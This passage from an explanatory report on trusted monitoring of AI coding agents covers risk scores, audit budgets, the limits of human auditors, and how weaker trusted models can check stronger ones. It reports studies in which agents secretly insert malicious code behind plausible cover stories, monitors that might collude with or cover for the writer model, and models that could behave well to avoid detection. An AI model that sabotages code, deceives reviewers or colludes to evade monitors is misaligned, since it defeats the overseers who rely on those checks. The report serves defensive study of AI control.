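| StarBERT | 11.5% | 23.6% | 68.9% |
| iCodeLlama-34B, not fine-tuned | 10.8% | 18.0% | 69.2% |
| iCodeLlama-34B, fine-tuned | 23.6% | 35.7% | 83.0% |
| iDiffLlama-13B, not fine-tuned | 12.1% | 22.6% | 75.7% |
| iDiffLlama-13B, fine-tuned | 26.2% | 42.3% | 88.5% |

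StarBERT is an older type of language model. The two Llama models are generative models that Meta had trained further on its own code, and it had also trained one of them, iDiffLlama, on past diffs. Fine-tuning here means training the model again on diffs labelled by whether they had caused a severe fault.

Without fine-tuning, both Llama models did worse than the regression, even though the regression did not use the code itself. They caught 35% to 42% fewer faults at the 5% budget, 19% to 35% fewer at 10%, and 10% to 18% fewer at 50%. Abreu and colleagues got these results by training a small separate classifier on each model's internal representation of a diff.

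Fine-tuning reversed the result at the smaller budgets. The best model, iDiffLlama-13B, caught 40% more faults than the regression at the 5% budget, 52% more at 10% and 5% more at 50%. It also beat the larger iCodeLlama-34B, and Abreu and colleagues attribute this to iDiffLlama's training on past diffs. In a second part of Meta, with 160 severe faults, the same model caught 21.9%, 39.4% and 88.8% of them at the same budgets, against 11.9%, 26.3% and 84.4% for the regression used there. The advantage therefore seems real, although there were only 305 faults in the first part, so each of the smaller catch rates could be off by about five percentage points.

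The best model's results are close to the d = 1 row of the two-curve model, which gives 26%, 39% and 84%. If the resemblance holds at smaller budgets, the best model would catch only about 15% of severe faults at a 2% budget. At the 5% budget, it held back about 9,050 diffs to catch 80 faults, a precision of only 0.9%. These catch rates measure the score alone, because Abreu and colleagues counted a fault as caught if its diff was held back, whether or not anyone found the fault.

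The 2024 study is out of date because its models are several generations old. For the current score, Adams and colleagues give a catch rate of 60% at a 10% budget, but this is an example, not a test result. The 2024 study is also a limited guide to sabotage, because engineers who cause outages by accident are not trying to make their diffs look safe.

Meta has since used the score to decide which changes can skip checks. During one major event in 2024, it let through more than 10,000 changes that an old-style code freeze would have blocked, with minimal effect on its services (Meta, 2025). For automated review, Adams and colleagues describe cut-offs that depend on whether a person or an AI tool wrote the change. By default, only the safest 5% of human-written changes qualify. For AI tools, the safest 20% of changes qualify, or the safest 50% if the tool's instructions have a good safety record.

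After Meta relaxed one of these cut-offs from the safest 25% to the safest 50%, its system approved about 60% of eligible diffs. Diffs that went through the system caused production incidents at one-fiftieth the rate of other diffs, but this makes the system look better than it is, since Meta had selected those diffs for being low-risk. In the 2024 study, the half of diffs rated safest contained 11.5% of the severe faults, even with the best model.

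Meta has also tested giving the riskiest changes more human attention. *Code Reviewer Recommendation for High Risk Diffs at Scale*, by Paraspatki, Reznicek and colleagues, reports a 2026 randomised trial on more than 15,000 diffs from the top 5% by risk. In half of the experiment, Meta assigned an extra reviewer and warned authors who tried to merge without approval. This raised the share of diffs whose final version fell below the high-risk threshold by 9.56%, and reviewing took only 0.45% longer. The small increase in review time is encouraging, but a lower risk score is weaker evidence than fewer outages would be.

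### When a warning is worth raising

So far the audit budget has been a given. Trębacz and colleagues at OpenAI offer a way to work out which warnings deserve someone's time. Their automated code reviewer should favour findings with a high value of:

```
P(correct) × C_saved - C_human verification - P(incorrect) × C_false alarm
```

P(correct) is the chance that the finding is right, and P(incorrect) is the chance that it is wrong. C_saved is the cost that a correct warning avoids, C_human verification is the cost of checking it, and C_false alarm is the further damage from a wrong one, such as lost trust in the tool. A warning is worth raising if the total is above zero. With S, V and F for the three costs, this happens when:

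```
P(correct) > (V + F) / (S + F)
```

Suppose an ordinary bug would take up two hours of a developer's time later, checking a warning takes 10 minutes, and a false alarm does further harm equivalent to 20 minutes of work. The reviewer should then comment only if the warning has at least a 30 / 140, or 21%, chance of being correct. At a precision of 3%, the developer's average net loss would be about 26 minutes per warning.

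If a backdoor would create 1,000 hours of work for the company, and auditors recognise only half of the backdoors they examine, auditing one saves 500 hours on average. An audit takes an hour, and the damage from a false alarm is again 20 minutes. The break-even precision falls to about 0.27%, and at a precision of 3% each audit saves a net average of almost 14 hours.

The formula can also show whether the budget is too small. In the two-curve model with d = 2.3, the harmful curve is about eight times as high as the harmless one at the cut-off. The 200th change, the least suspicious on the list, therefore has about a 0.8% chance of being harmful, compared with an average of 3% for all 200. At these invented costs, 0.8% is still three times the break-even point, so the budget is too small. The company should pay for nearly 600 audits, which would raise the catch rate from 60% to about 77%.

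OpenAI's product reviewer is in the same position as the first example. Trębacz and colleagues accepted a somewhat lower catch rate to get fewer false alarms, because developers stop using a tool that wastes their time. The reviewer comments on 36% of the pull requests that OpenAI's Codex tool writes entirely by itself, and 46% of those comments lead to a code change. For automated checks during training, OpenAI accepts more false alarms in order to catch more problems, because nobody has to read each alarm.

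Meta optimised its risk score for a high catch rate rather than precision because severe faults are so rare, according to *Moving Faster and Reducing Risk Using LLMs in Release Deployment* (Abreu, 2024).

A safety monitor can tolerate low precision for the same reason, but it may still raise very few alerts. According to SecurityBrief, OpenAI's monitor for its internal coding agents sent human reviewers about 1,000 conversations out of tens of millions in five months. That is at most about one in 10,000, or roughly seven a day, and many came from staff deliberately testing the monitor. Serious misbehaviour may be far rarer than ordinary bugs, and each alert takes security staff time to review. A low break-even point justifies sending doubtful cases to people, but the number sent still depends on how many look even slightly suspicious.

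Operators can move the cut-off without retraining the model. For example, they can tell OpenAI's reviewer to report only the most critical problems, as many problems as possible, or something in between. When Dong added one sentence telling the auditor to look for problems that the visible tests did not cover, it flagged 25 of 56 defective programs, up from 10. It also flagged 12.5 percentage points more of the correct programs, though that increase could be due to chance. A company therefore needs to measure the catch rate again, at its actual audit budget, whenever it changes its monitor's instructions.

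## How well people catch what the screen sends them

The example of 10,000 changes a week assumed that auditors recognise half of the harmful changes they examine. That share matters as much as the monitor's catch rate, since the two are multiplied to give the share of harmful changes caught overall. A harmful change that the monitor flags still gets through if the auditors pass it. Auditors also have a false positive rate, and when they condemn a harmless change, the company has to rewrite it and perhaps investigate.

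### Developers working with a sabotaging agent

*Coding With "Enemy"* (2026) tested how often developers notice sabotage by an AI agent they are working with. More than 100 people each spent about five hours on a coding project with one of four models: Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro or MiniMax M2.7. The agent also had a hidden task that involved adding malicious code. Ninety-four percent of the developers failed to detect the sabotage. Their feedback pointed to three reasons: they had reviewed very little of the code, the agent had a plausible cover story, and they trusted it too much.

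When a safety monitor warned developers in one version of the experiment, sabotage succeeded less often, but 56% of the developers still accepted the malicious code. The other 44% is close to the assumed half, but developers can reject code without recognising sabotage. For the same reason, subtracting 56% from 94% would not give the monitor's effect.

The participants were working developers trying to finish a project with the agent's help. A dedicated auditor has time set aside to review the change, hasn't been working with the agent that wrote it, and knows that a monitor found it suspicious. Auditors should therefore do better, though the experiment can't show by how much. The experiment is more direct evidence against a cheaper arrangement, in which the monitor's warning goes to the developer who asked for the code.

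### Looking for flaws on purpose

Asking reviewers to focus on security made them eight times as likely to detect a vulnerability in an online code review experiment by Braz, Aeberhard and colleagues (*Less is More*, 2022). Most of the 150 participants had at least three years of professional experience. Giving them a security checklist as well brought no significant further gain, even when the checklist was tailored to the flaws in the change they were reviewing.

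Even reviewers who are looking for security flaws miss many of them. For an experiment published in 2013, researchers hired 30 developers to review a small web application with seven known vulnerabilities of three common types. None found all seven, and the more experienced developers were not reliably more accurate. Developers who reported more real vulnerabilities also tended to report more false ones. Some of the difference between them may therefore have come from their cut-offs for calling something a flaw, which can move in people as they can in a monitor.

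### When almost every change is harmless

In the example, 6 of the 200 changes in the audit queue are harmful, so each of the five auditors sees about one harmful change a week among 39 harmless ones. Psychologists have studied this situation for two decades by having people search images for rare targets. In *Rare targets are often missed in visual search* (2005), Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner had people look for tools among other objects, and later experiments used realistic X-ray images of baggage. A third set of figures comes from a baggage-search game described in the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*.

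| Search task | Missed when targets were more common | Missed when targets were rare |
|---|---|---|
| Tools among other objects | 7% (in half of the images) | 30% (in 1%) |
| Baggage X-rays | 20% (in half of the images) | 46% (in 2%) |
| Baggage-search game | 8% (items appearing over 1% of the time) | 73% (items appearing under 0.15%) |

The players in the game seemed to respond to how rare each kind of item was, not only to how often forbidden items appeared overall. If code auditors behave the same way, they will be worst at catching the kinds of sabotage they have never seen.

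Training does not remove the low-prevalence effect. *Prevalence effects in newly trained airport checkpoint screeners* (Wolfe, Brunelli and colleagues, 2013) found it in people who had just learned the job. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications and found no reliable difference in the effect between novices and professionals such as radiologists.

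The leading explanation is that people adjust two thresholds when targets become rare. They give up searching sooner, and in the 2005 experiment they were much quicker to declare an image empty. They also demand more evidence before they call something a target. Caruso and colleagues found a large shift in this second threshold across the 62 comparisons, but no reliable change in people's ability to tell targets from other objects.

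In the two-curve model, such a shift can let many more harmful changes through. Suppose an auditor separates harmful changes from harmless ones with a d of 2, and condemns any change that looks at least 1 standard deviation worse than the average harmless one. The auditor catches 84% of the harmful changes and wrongly condemns 16% of the harmless ones. After months of harmless changes, the auditor's cut-off drifts up to 2 standard deviations. The catch rate falls to 50% and the false positive rate to 2.3%, although the auditor can still tell the two kinds apart equally well. Such a shift makes sense if all mistakes are equally bad, but not if a missed backdoor is far worse than a false alarm.

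The size of the effect in code audits is uncertain. People in these experiments usually spent seconds on each image, while an auditor might spend an hour on a change and can run the code. Caruso and colleagues also found larger shifts in smaller studies, so the average may be too high.

The shift was also larger in experiments that told people after every image whether they had been right. Code auditors seldom get that feedback. In some sorting tasks without feedback, people shifted the other way and began to count milder cases as targets. An auditor who never learns the truth might start to judge code malicious when it is only unusual.

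A whole company can drift in a similar way. Researchers from Oxford, the nonprofit SaferAI and elsewhere applied methods from industries such as aviation to a generic AI company that uses coding agents (Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues, 2026, *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*). They describe how staff might remove monitoring rules that have never caught anything real and leave review requirements unchanged as the number of pull requests grows. Each decision looks sensible by itself, but all of them weaken the same checks.

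### Reading the agent's explanation first

Carlucci and colleagues also describe a problem they call rationale-anchored review. A coding agent submits its code with an explanation of what the code does and why. A reviewer who reads the explanation before or alongside the code tends to check whether the code matches the stated intent, and may never work out independently what the code does. They argue that this affects careful reviewers as well as hurried ones, so more time would not fix it. Over months, the agent's judgement also shapes the tests and documentation that a reviewer might use as an independent check.

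Carlucci and colleagues based this analysis on public documents and did not measure how strong the anchoring is. They also assumed that nobody in the system was trying to defeat the checks. An untrusted model hiding something could tailor its explanation to the reviewer, which would presumably make the problem worse. Participants in *Coding With "Enemy"* mentioned a "plausible cover story", which fits this concern.

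An experiment on a different kind of text shows how strongly anchoring can affect code review. In *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews* (2024), Tufano, Martin-Lopez and colleagues planted 48 faults in 12 small programs and collected 72 reviews from 29 developers. They asked each developer to review three programs: one from scratch, one starting with a ChatGPT review, which on average mentioned 42% of a program's planted faults, and one starting with a review that listed every planted fault, which they presented as the work of an AI tool.

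| Starting point | Planted faults in the final review (median) | Time taken (median) |
|---|---|---|
| No review | 50% | 37 minutes |
| ChatGPT's review | 50% | 42 minutes |
| Review listing every planted fault | 100% | 50 minutes |

When developers started with ChatGPT's review, they kept most of its comments and found barely any planted faults beyond those it had already named. They concentrated on the lines it pointed to. Across all the programs, they commented on 371 different lines, compared with 484 when developers wrote reviews from scratch. With ChatGPT's help, developers found more minor problems but did not find a larger number of serious ones, and they were no more confident in their reviews. The differences in time were not statistically significant.

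Most of the planted faults concerned code quality, such as duplicated code or misleading documentation, and no program was longer than about 530 lines. The 50% figure therefore only loosely supports the assumption that auditors recognise half of the harmful changes they see.

Auditors should see the agent's explanation, because a mismatch between the stated purpose and the code is one of the best signs of harm. But they could first read the engineer's original request, then read the code and write down what it does, before reading the explanation. Tufano and colleagues similarly recommend that people inspect the code themselves before reading an AI-written review.

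### More time and a written reason

Extra time, the simplest remedy for the rare-target effect, has a poor record. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) reviews earlier attempts. Making people wait before they could answer did not remove the effect, and neither did showing them which parts of an image they had not yet looked at. Having two people search each image gave mixed results, and for code it would double the work of every audit.

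Time did not guarantee good results in code review either. For *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) paid contractors to look for bugs in short pieces of code written by ChatGPT. The contractors had a median of five years' experience with Python and spent about 50 minutes on each piece. They could run the code and look things up, yet AI models caught many more of the bugs. McAleese and colleagues attributed this mainly to the contractors' shorter reviews, then to gaps in their knowledge of particular software libraries, and then to the difficulty of the bugs. More time might help auditors write longer reviews, but an auditor who doesn't know a library needs help from a colleague who does.

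A written reason with each flag tells the auditor where to look. *iCodeReviewer* (2025) describes a security reviewer that gives each issue a category, a location and a description. Before a person sees the list, the model explains each issue again, drops those it now rates as unreasonable and puts the most severe first. Results from Tufano and colleagues suggest that the value of such reasons depends on how many of the faults the review covers. Developers usually kept all the planted faults when the starting review named every one, but did no better than with no help when it named fewer than half.

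A monitor's reason for flagging a change is most useful when it is right, and can mislead auditors when the monitor flags the right change for the wrong reason. Suppose a monitor flags a change for a clumsy but harmless password check, while the real backdoor is in another file. An auditor who finds the password check harmless may then clear the whole change. To reduce that risk, the company could ask auditors to reach a verdict on the whole change before they see the reason, and to record separately whether the reason was correct.

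### Planting known harmful changes

*How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* reports that many airports address the rarity of threats by inserting stored pictures of bombs, guns and knives into the X-ray images of real bags. Screeners then see threats more often and get regular feedback, and managers can measure how many threats the screeners catch. In the United States, screeners whose monthly results fall below a set standard must take remedial training, according to Becker and colleagues.

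Becker and colleagues had students search for particular letters among similar shapes, and scattered 50 extra displays, each containing a target, among the ordinary ones. In one experiment, this raised the detection rate on the ordinary displays from 68.7% to 74.4%, with no increase in false alarms. Hopkin reports in *Baggage Screeners Detect Danger Better with More Danger to Detect* that the newly trained airport screeners also did better during a run of bags with many threats, and that the improvement lasted after threats became rare again.

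The main weakness is that the benefit is limited to the kind of target people see more often. When students had to look for two different letters and the extra displays contained only one of them, they got no better at finding the other. Eye tracking showed that this was because they looked first at shapes resembling the letter they had been seeing more often. A company that plants only stolen-password backdoors might train its auditors to find little else. Its planted changes need to cover many kinds of harm, including research bugs, and the company needs to keep adding new ones.

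Suppose that each week the company in the example replaces the 20 lowest-ranked of the 200 changes in its audit queue with 20 harmful changes it has planted. The removed changes would have included only about 0.2 harmful ones on average, because each had less than a 1% chance of being harmful. The harmful share of the queue rises from 3% to about 13%. To stop as many real harmful changes as before, the auditors would have to recognise about 52% of the ones they see instead of 50%. The gain in the letter experiment was nearly six points, though the gain in code would probably not be exactly the same.

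Planting changes also lets the company measure the auditors' catch rate instead of assuming it is 50%. If they catch 12 of the 20, the estimated rate for such changes is 60%, but the true rate could plausibly be from 36% to 81%. After five weeks at the same rate, with 60 caught out of 100, the range narrows to roughly 50% to 70%. Carlucci and colleagues recommend that companies track the quality of a sample of reviews alongside the number of agent-written pull requests per reviewer, and planted changes are one way to measure that quality. The company must make sure that planted changes the auditors miss never reach the shared code.

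Auditors should hear the result soon after each planted change. Students who got feedback on the extra displays detected 75.1% of targets overall, compared with 68.0% for those who did not. Caruso and colleagues found that feedback makes the rare-target effect worse, but in most of their experiments with feedback, people got the result for every image, which kept reminding them how rare targets were. Feedback on planted changes has the opposite effect, because it reminds auditors that harmful changes do turn up.

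### Critiques written by models

OpenAI tried another remedy in 2024, when McAleese and colleagues trained a version of GPT-4, called CriticGPT, to critique code. Contractors inserted subtle bugs into code that ChatGPT had written and described each bug as if they had found it in review. They also checked that an AI critic missed the bug in at least one of three attempts. They then compared several critiques of the altered code, and OpenAI trained CriticGPT to write the kind they rated highly. Because the contractors planted the bugs and tried to make them hard to find, the test resembles sabotage more closely than a test on accidental errors would.

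CriticGPT caught far more of the planted bugs than contractors reviewing the code alone, and so did an ordinary version of ChatGPT. CriticGPT also raised more trivial complaints and reported more nonexistent bugs than the contractors did. Longer critiques included more real bugs but also more false ones, which is the same trade-off as in setting a monitor's cut-off.

Contractors who started from CriticGPT's critique wrote much more complete reviews than contractors without it. Their reviews were no more thorough than CriticGPT's alone, but they removed some of its false claims. In this test, contractors sometimes added comments of their own, but more often kept or deleted the model's. This filtering is valuable when false alarms are the main problem, but less so when the model has missed the backdoor.

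Critiques also led reviewers to find fault with work that had already passed review. McAleese and colleagues took answers from ChatGPT's training data that a first contractor had rated flawless, most of them not code. When CriticGPT claimed to find a problem, a second contractor who saw the critique rated the answer substantially lower in 24% of cases. Without critiques, second contractors gave similarly low ratings to only 6% of answers first rated flawless. Part of the difference comes from selection, because the 24% covers only answers CriticGPT had criticized.

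CriticGPT reviewed short pieces of code and could not open other files, and McAleese and colleagues did not study bugs spread across many lines. Newer reviewers, including the one OpenAI now uses on its own pull requests, can search a whole repository. But better access does not ensure that a critique improves the code. *Autonomous Code Review* (2026) had AI models from different companies review and correct one another's solutions to 12 software problems. Of 40 completed attempts, 4 passed a set of hidden tests, and all 4 had already passed before the review. The experiment was very small and involved no human reviewers, so it is weak evidence of how a critique would affect an auditor's work.

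In an audit, the critic must also be a model that the company trusts, since an untrusted one could steer the auditor away from the harmful lines. If the critic is the same trusted model that gave the suspicion score, it is likely to miss the same problems in its critique that it missed when scoring. A second trusted model would give the auditor a somewhat more independent opinion, which would be most useful after the auditor has written down their own.

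## How much weaker the trusted model can be

A weaker model is easier to trust but more likely to misread code. The monitor in the example of 10,000 weekly changes has a d of about 2.3 and ranks 6 of the 10 harmful changes high enough for an audit. A weaker monitor with a d of 1.5 would rank only about 3 that high. A stronger one with a d of 3 could rank about 8 that high, but the company would have less reason to trust its scores.

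Weaker models are often cheaper too, which matters when a monitor reads every change. But older models are not always cheap. GPT-4 cost more per token than the GPT-5 models that came after it. Developers make small, cheap models by training them to imitate larger ones. A model made this way might pick up the larger model's bad tendencies along with its skills, so small size alone is a poor reason to trust a monitor.

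### Grounds for trusting a monitor

Anthropic's *Sabotage Risk Report* of February 2026 assesses whether Claude Opus 4.6 might tamper with the company's work. Anthropic used Claude Opus 4.5 and earlier models to run or score some of the tests, so it had to explain why it trusted them not to cover for their successor. Its main reason is that people spent dozens of hours reviewing the older models' outputs. The report also says that Opus 4.5 has consistently behaved as expected in real use.

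Human review can rule out frequent dishonesty but not rare dishonesty. If people checked 300 outputs and found nothing wrong, the true rate of dishonest outputs could still be as high as 1%. If a monitor lied only about backdoors, reviewers might never see a case in which it had a reason to lie. They could get better evidence by checking its scores on planted backdoors, if the monitor could not tell these from real ones.

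The argument from real use draws on far more outputs. Anthropic reasons that so many people have used its earlier models, including for high-stakes work, that a model consistently pursuing harmful goals would probably have left warning signs. Its own staff and many outside researchers have also looked for such signs. When testers tried to make Opus 4.5 scheme, it schemed too clumsily to escape notice.

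Models' limited ability to reason without writing it out also provides some reassurance. Without written reasoning, Opus 4.5 could solve about half of the maths problems that take a person around three minutes. A model with this limit would have trouble planning anything elaborate without leaving a trace in its written reasoning.

Anthropic says the argument from experience works only for a model that was trained similarly to an earlier model with a good record and is not dramatically more capable than it. Even then, someone could have tampered with the training data. A model could also behave well for months to avoid being caught, though Anthropic thinks this is very unlikely to happen without earlier, less careful failures.

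These arguments favour an older model over a new one of the same ability, because the older model has a longer record. They also make trust in one model depend on trust in another. For example, Anthropic asked Opus 4.5 to check the tasks used to train Opus 4.6 for anything that might encourage a model to seek power. Apart from a few tasks where the check failed to run, none scored above 18 out of 100. If Opus 4.5 had a blind spot here, the evidence for trusting Opus 4.6 would have the same gap.

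Anthropic has since become less confident about its newer models. In the document it published with Claude Fable 5.1, it raised its rating of the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned behaviour from very low to low, citing recent incidents in cybersecurity tests. This does not count directly against older models, but a company that trusts its newest models less has more reason to use older ones as monitors. The gap in ability between the monitor and the model it checks then grows with each release.

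### Turning a gap in ability into odds

Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, tried to measure how much such a gap matters. They treated oversight as a game between a model that tries to get something past an inspector and a model that inspects. They then gave each model two Elo ratings, one for each role. Elo ratings come from chess, where the difference between two players' ratings predicts how often each will win:

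```
p = 1 / (1 + 10^((E_writer - E_inspector) / 400))
```

Here p is the inspector's chance of winning, and the two E's are the players' ratings at this task. If the inspector's rating is 200 points lower, the exponent is 200 / 400, or 0.5. Since 10^0.5 is about 3.16, p is 1 / (1 + 3.16), or about 24%.

| Inspector's task rating compared with the writer's | Inspector's chance of winning |
|---|---|
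| 200 points higher | 76% |
| Equal | 50% |
| 200 points lower | 24% |
| 400 points lower | 9% |

A company choosing a monitor usually knows how capable a model is in general, not how well it inspects code. Engels and colleagues therefore modelled task skill as a function of general ability, g, with three phases:

```
E(g) = E1                   if g ≤ g1
     = E1 + α × (g - g1)    if g1 < g < g2
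     = E2                   if g ≥ g2
```

A model with general ability below g1 is too weak to do the task, and a slight improvement doesn't help. Between g1 and g2, each extra point of general ability adds α points of task skill. Above g2, the model has mastered the task, so further ability adds nothing. Engels and colleagues saw this pattern when they had models write programs to play a simple counting game. The weakest models' programs played about equally badly, and the strongest models had all found the winning strategy.

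The best choice of monitor depends on where the candidates lie on this curve. If two models are both above g2 for some kind of backdoor, the weaker one works just as well, so the company should pick whichever it trusts more. Between g1 and g2, choosing a weaker model because it is more trusted means missing more backdoors. If the only models the company trusts are below g1, they hardly help, and switching to a slightly better one would not change that. The same monitor could be above g2 for a password written openly in the code and below g1 for a flaw that depends on how five files interact.

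Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Variation in Verification*, found a similar pattern when 15 models checked one another's answers to about 4,400 problems in maths, general knowledge and reasoning. Models that were better at solving problems were usually better at checking answers. Extra ability helped most on problems of medium difficulty. It made little difference on easy problems, and on hard ones checking improved only once a model had passed a certain level of ability. In some cases, a model with 7 billion parameters was about as useful a checker as GPT-4o, though mainly because neither helped much.

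### The backdoor game

One game in Engels and colleagues' study closely resembles trusted monitoring. A writer model had to add a backdoor to a short program, so that the program still passed its tests but gave a wrong result for one particular input. An inspector model then judged whether the program contained a backdoor. The writer won if the backdoor worked and the inspector missed it. If the writer could not produce a working backdoor within five attempts, it lost without any inspection.

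The inspectors did well overall, with even the strongest writers winning only about half their games against the weakest inspectors. But the writers' skill at the task rose steeply with general ability, while the inspectors' rose only slightly. This is worrying for a company whose untrusted models improve quickly while its trusted model stays the same.

Engels and colleagues estimated from these trends that oversight would succeed only 10.0% of the time if the writer were 400 points ahead in general ability, as measured by Chatbot Arena ratings. These ratings come from people's votes on which of two models gave the better answer. The 14 models in the study had ratings from 1,103 to 1,377, so the largest gap in any game was 274 points. The 10.0% estimate extends the straight lines beyond that range and assumes that neither side's skill levels off.

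A simplified calculation shows how the success rate can drop so fast. Suppose that the strongest writer and the weakest inspector, 274 points apart in general ability, are evenly matched. A gap of 400 points requires a writer with another 126 points. If each of those adds three points of task skill, the writer gains 378, and the inspector's chance of success falls from 50% to about 10%. The slope of three is invented to reproduce the result, but the reasoning is the same. The whole drop comes from the extra 126 points of general ability, which no model in the study had.

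Engels and colleagues also found a reason to doubt that the line would stay straight. The smarter writers won more often because they produced more working backdoors. An inspector was no more likely to miss a working backdoor if a smarter model had written it.

If that remained true, the inspectors' miss rate would limit how often writers could win. Suppose inspectors miss 60% of working backdoors, whoever writes them. A writer that produces a working backdoor in 30% of games wins 18% of games, one that does so in 80% wins 48%, and one that always does so wins 60%, the maximum. So the inspectors' success rate would never fall below 40%. For it to fall to 10%, they would have to miss 90% of working backdoors.

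For a company with a very capable coding model, the miss rate on working backdoors is more useful, because the model will rarely fail to write working code. The study gives some hope that this rate doesn't rise quickly with the ability of the model writing the backdoors. But the evidence covers only short programs and models from early 2025 or before, and Engels and colleagues say that people would often find the backdoors obvious. A much more capable model may be able to hide backdoors in ways that none of these models could.

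The game also doesn't measure false alarms. In the procedure Engels and colleagues describe, inspectors judge only programs with a working backdoor, so an inspector that called every program suspicious would never lose. Some of the difference between inspectors could therefore come from how readily they raise an alarm, and the 10.0% can't be read as a catch rate at a 2% audit budget.

The pattern for accidental errors seems to be different from the one for backdoors in this game. Zhou and colleagues found that stronger models' errors were harder for other models to detect than weaker models' errors. This is likely because a strong model avoids the obvious mistakes, so the ones that remain are subtle. A backdoor is a fault added deliberately to a working program, and making it subtle is a separate skill from avoiding mistakes. The study did not include code, but if the result also holds there,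 a fixed monitor will find fewer of the accidental bugs in each new model's work, even if it remains equally good at finding backdoors.

### A chain of monitors

A company could also bridge a large capability gap in steps. A trusted model checks a somewhat stronger one, which then becomes trusted and checks a stronger one still. Engels and colleagues call this nested scalable oversight. Every step has to succeed, so the overall chance of success is the product of the chances at each step.

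In one example, the untrusted model is 500 points ahead of the trusted one in general ability and 300 points ahead at the task, and task skill rises point for point with general ability. A single check succeeds 15% of the time. With one intermediate model halfway between them, each check has a 43% chance of succeeding, and both succeed 18% of the time. With two intermediate models, each check has a 55% chance, but all three succeed only 16% of the time. In this example, adding one intermediate model helps a little, and adding a second loses part of that gain.

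The method works best in games that favour the inspector when both players are equally capable. If the writer has the advantage at equal ability, a single check is best, because shorter steps cannot remove that advantage and each extra step adds another chance to fail. The calculation also assumes that the steps are independent, but a model that passed its check by deceiving the first monitor would then run the next check.

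### Whether checking is cheaper than writing

A weaker monitor is more promising if finding a fault takes less work than writing the code. Trębacz and colleagues at OpenAI argue that it often does. A model writing a change may have to search through many possible solutions, while a reviewer can pick a few ways the change might fail and test those.

OpenAI varied how much its reviewer, GPT-5.1-Codex, could think before answering. It tested the reviewer on issues that an earlier reviewer had raised in OpenAI's own code and that people had confirmed. Even with a small fraction of the tokens used to write the code, the reviewer found a large share of the serious issues. More thinking mostly made the reviewer better calibrated and reduced false alarms.

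The reviewer consistently found a larger share of the known issues in human-written code than in code written by OpenAI's Codex models. Its catch rate on model-written code also fell faster when it had less time to think. A company cutting monitoring costs therefore has to be most careful with model-written code, which is what trusted monitoring is meant to check.

Results from everyday use support the same conclusion. Authors acted on 53% of the reviewer's comments on human-written pull requests and 46% of its comments on those written by Codex. This difference may have causes other than weaker review of model-written code. The two groups of pull requests probably involve different tasks, and an author may abandon a model's failed attempt instead of correcting it. Trębacz and colleagues consider the reviewer similarly effective on both and see no sign that oversight has meaningfully weakened.

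These tests only partly show how well a weaker monitor would work. OpenAI gave a strong model less time to think, but a model that knows less may not recognise a flaw however long it thinks. The test set also contained only issues that an earlier OpenAI model had already found, so it couldn't measure how often the reviewer misses problems that the earlier model also missed.

### Using the strongest model as the monitor

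Marcus Williams, who works on monitoring at OpenAI, favours mainly using the company's most powerful models as monitors, with older models also reading the same work. His main reason is that the misbehaviour OpenAI sees usually comes from a model trying too hard to complete its task, or to appear to have completed it. A model with this fault has no obvious reason to cover up for another model that shares it, so it makes sense to choose the monitor that understands the most.

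Critics object that a model scheming against the company could decide not to report on itself. Williams accepts that this is a concern and says OpenAI needs to watch for such collusion and measure it.

Suppose a strong monitor ranks 80% of harmful changes among the most suspicious 2% of all changes when it scores honestly, and none when it covers for the model that wrote the code. A weaker trusted monitor always ranks 50% of them there. The strong monitor is the better choice if the chance of a cover-up is below 37.5%. Someone who thinks today's models are very unlikely to scheme might conclude that the strong monitor is clearly better.

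That person should instead use the chance of a cover-up in cases where the writer has planted a backdoor. If the monitor is the same model, the backdoor is evidence that the monitor has the same motive, so the chance could be well above 37.5%. The chance of a cover-up is close to zero for accidental bugs. Williams therefore has a strong case about the faults that OpenAI has mostly seen, while his critics have a strong case about deliberate sabotage, which trusted monitoring is designed to catch.

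The company can also split its audits between the two monitors. If each selects 100 of the 200 changes, both have stricter cut-offs, and in the two-curve model the catch rate drops to 72% for the strong monitor and 39% for the trusted one.

| Who chooses the 200 changes | Catch rate if the strong monitor is honest | Catch rate if it covers for the writer |
|---|---|---|
| Strong monitor | 80% | 0% |
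| Trusted monitor | 50% | 50% |
| 100 each | At least 72% | 39% |

Dividing the audits between the strong monitor and the trusted monitor lowers the catch rate by at most 8 percentage points if the strong monitor is honest, and preserves most of the trusted monitor's catch rate if it is not. This is close to what Williams describes, provided that a change flagged by an older model can go to a person even when the newest model does not flag it.

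A model can also judge its own work too leniently without any plan to deceive. In *Self-Attribution Bias*, Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026) had models write fixes for real software problems and rate how likely the fixes were to be correct. When a fix appeared in a new conversation as if a user had supplied it, the ratings separated working fixes from failing ones almost perfectly, with an AUC of 0.99. When the model wrote and rated a fix in the same response, the AUC fell to 0.89, mainly because the model overrated its failed fixes.

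In the two-curve model, a drop in AUC from 0.99 to 0.89 lowers the catch rate at a 2% false positive rate from about 89% to about 38%. In another test, with insecure code, models were up to five times as likely to approve a change when they reviewed it as their own earlier work, and more time to think did not reliably help.

Khullar and colleagues found that a model's bias in checking its own code appeared when the code was in the model's part of the conversation. Telling the model that it had written the code made little difference. Moving the code to a new conversation largely avoided the bias, and any company that has a model check its own code should adopt this easy fix. But it would not stop a model from recognising its own code and deliberately protecting it.

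Tests with ready-made examples can hide this bias, because it is usually much weaker when another model wrote the code. A company that tests its monitor on a standard collection of bad code could therefore set its cut-off too high for the code the monitor will actually see. To avoid this, its tests should include changes written by the model it plans to monitor, presented to the monitor as they will be in practice.

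### Errors that models share

Choosing a different model removes the bias towards a model's own work but not the tendency to make the same mistakes. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* describes an experiment in which nine models judged answers from 39 others to academic questions. All nine judges gave higher marks to models whose mistakes resembled their own, even after the researchers accounted for those models' accuracy. One Qwen judge marked 71% of a small Qwen model's answers correct and 67% of a larger Llama model's, although on a multiple-choice version of the questions the Qwen model scored 41% and the Llama model 51%.

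A monitor with this tendency could judge a backdoor harmless for the same reason the writer expected it to look harmless. It would also be more likely to repeat an honest mistake than to notice it. The study used general questions, not code, so the size of the effect in code review is unknown.

The researchers built on an older measure of how far two models' errors overlap, which a company can use to compare monitors:

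```
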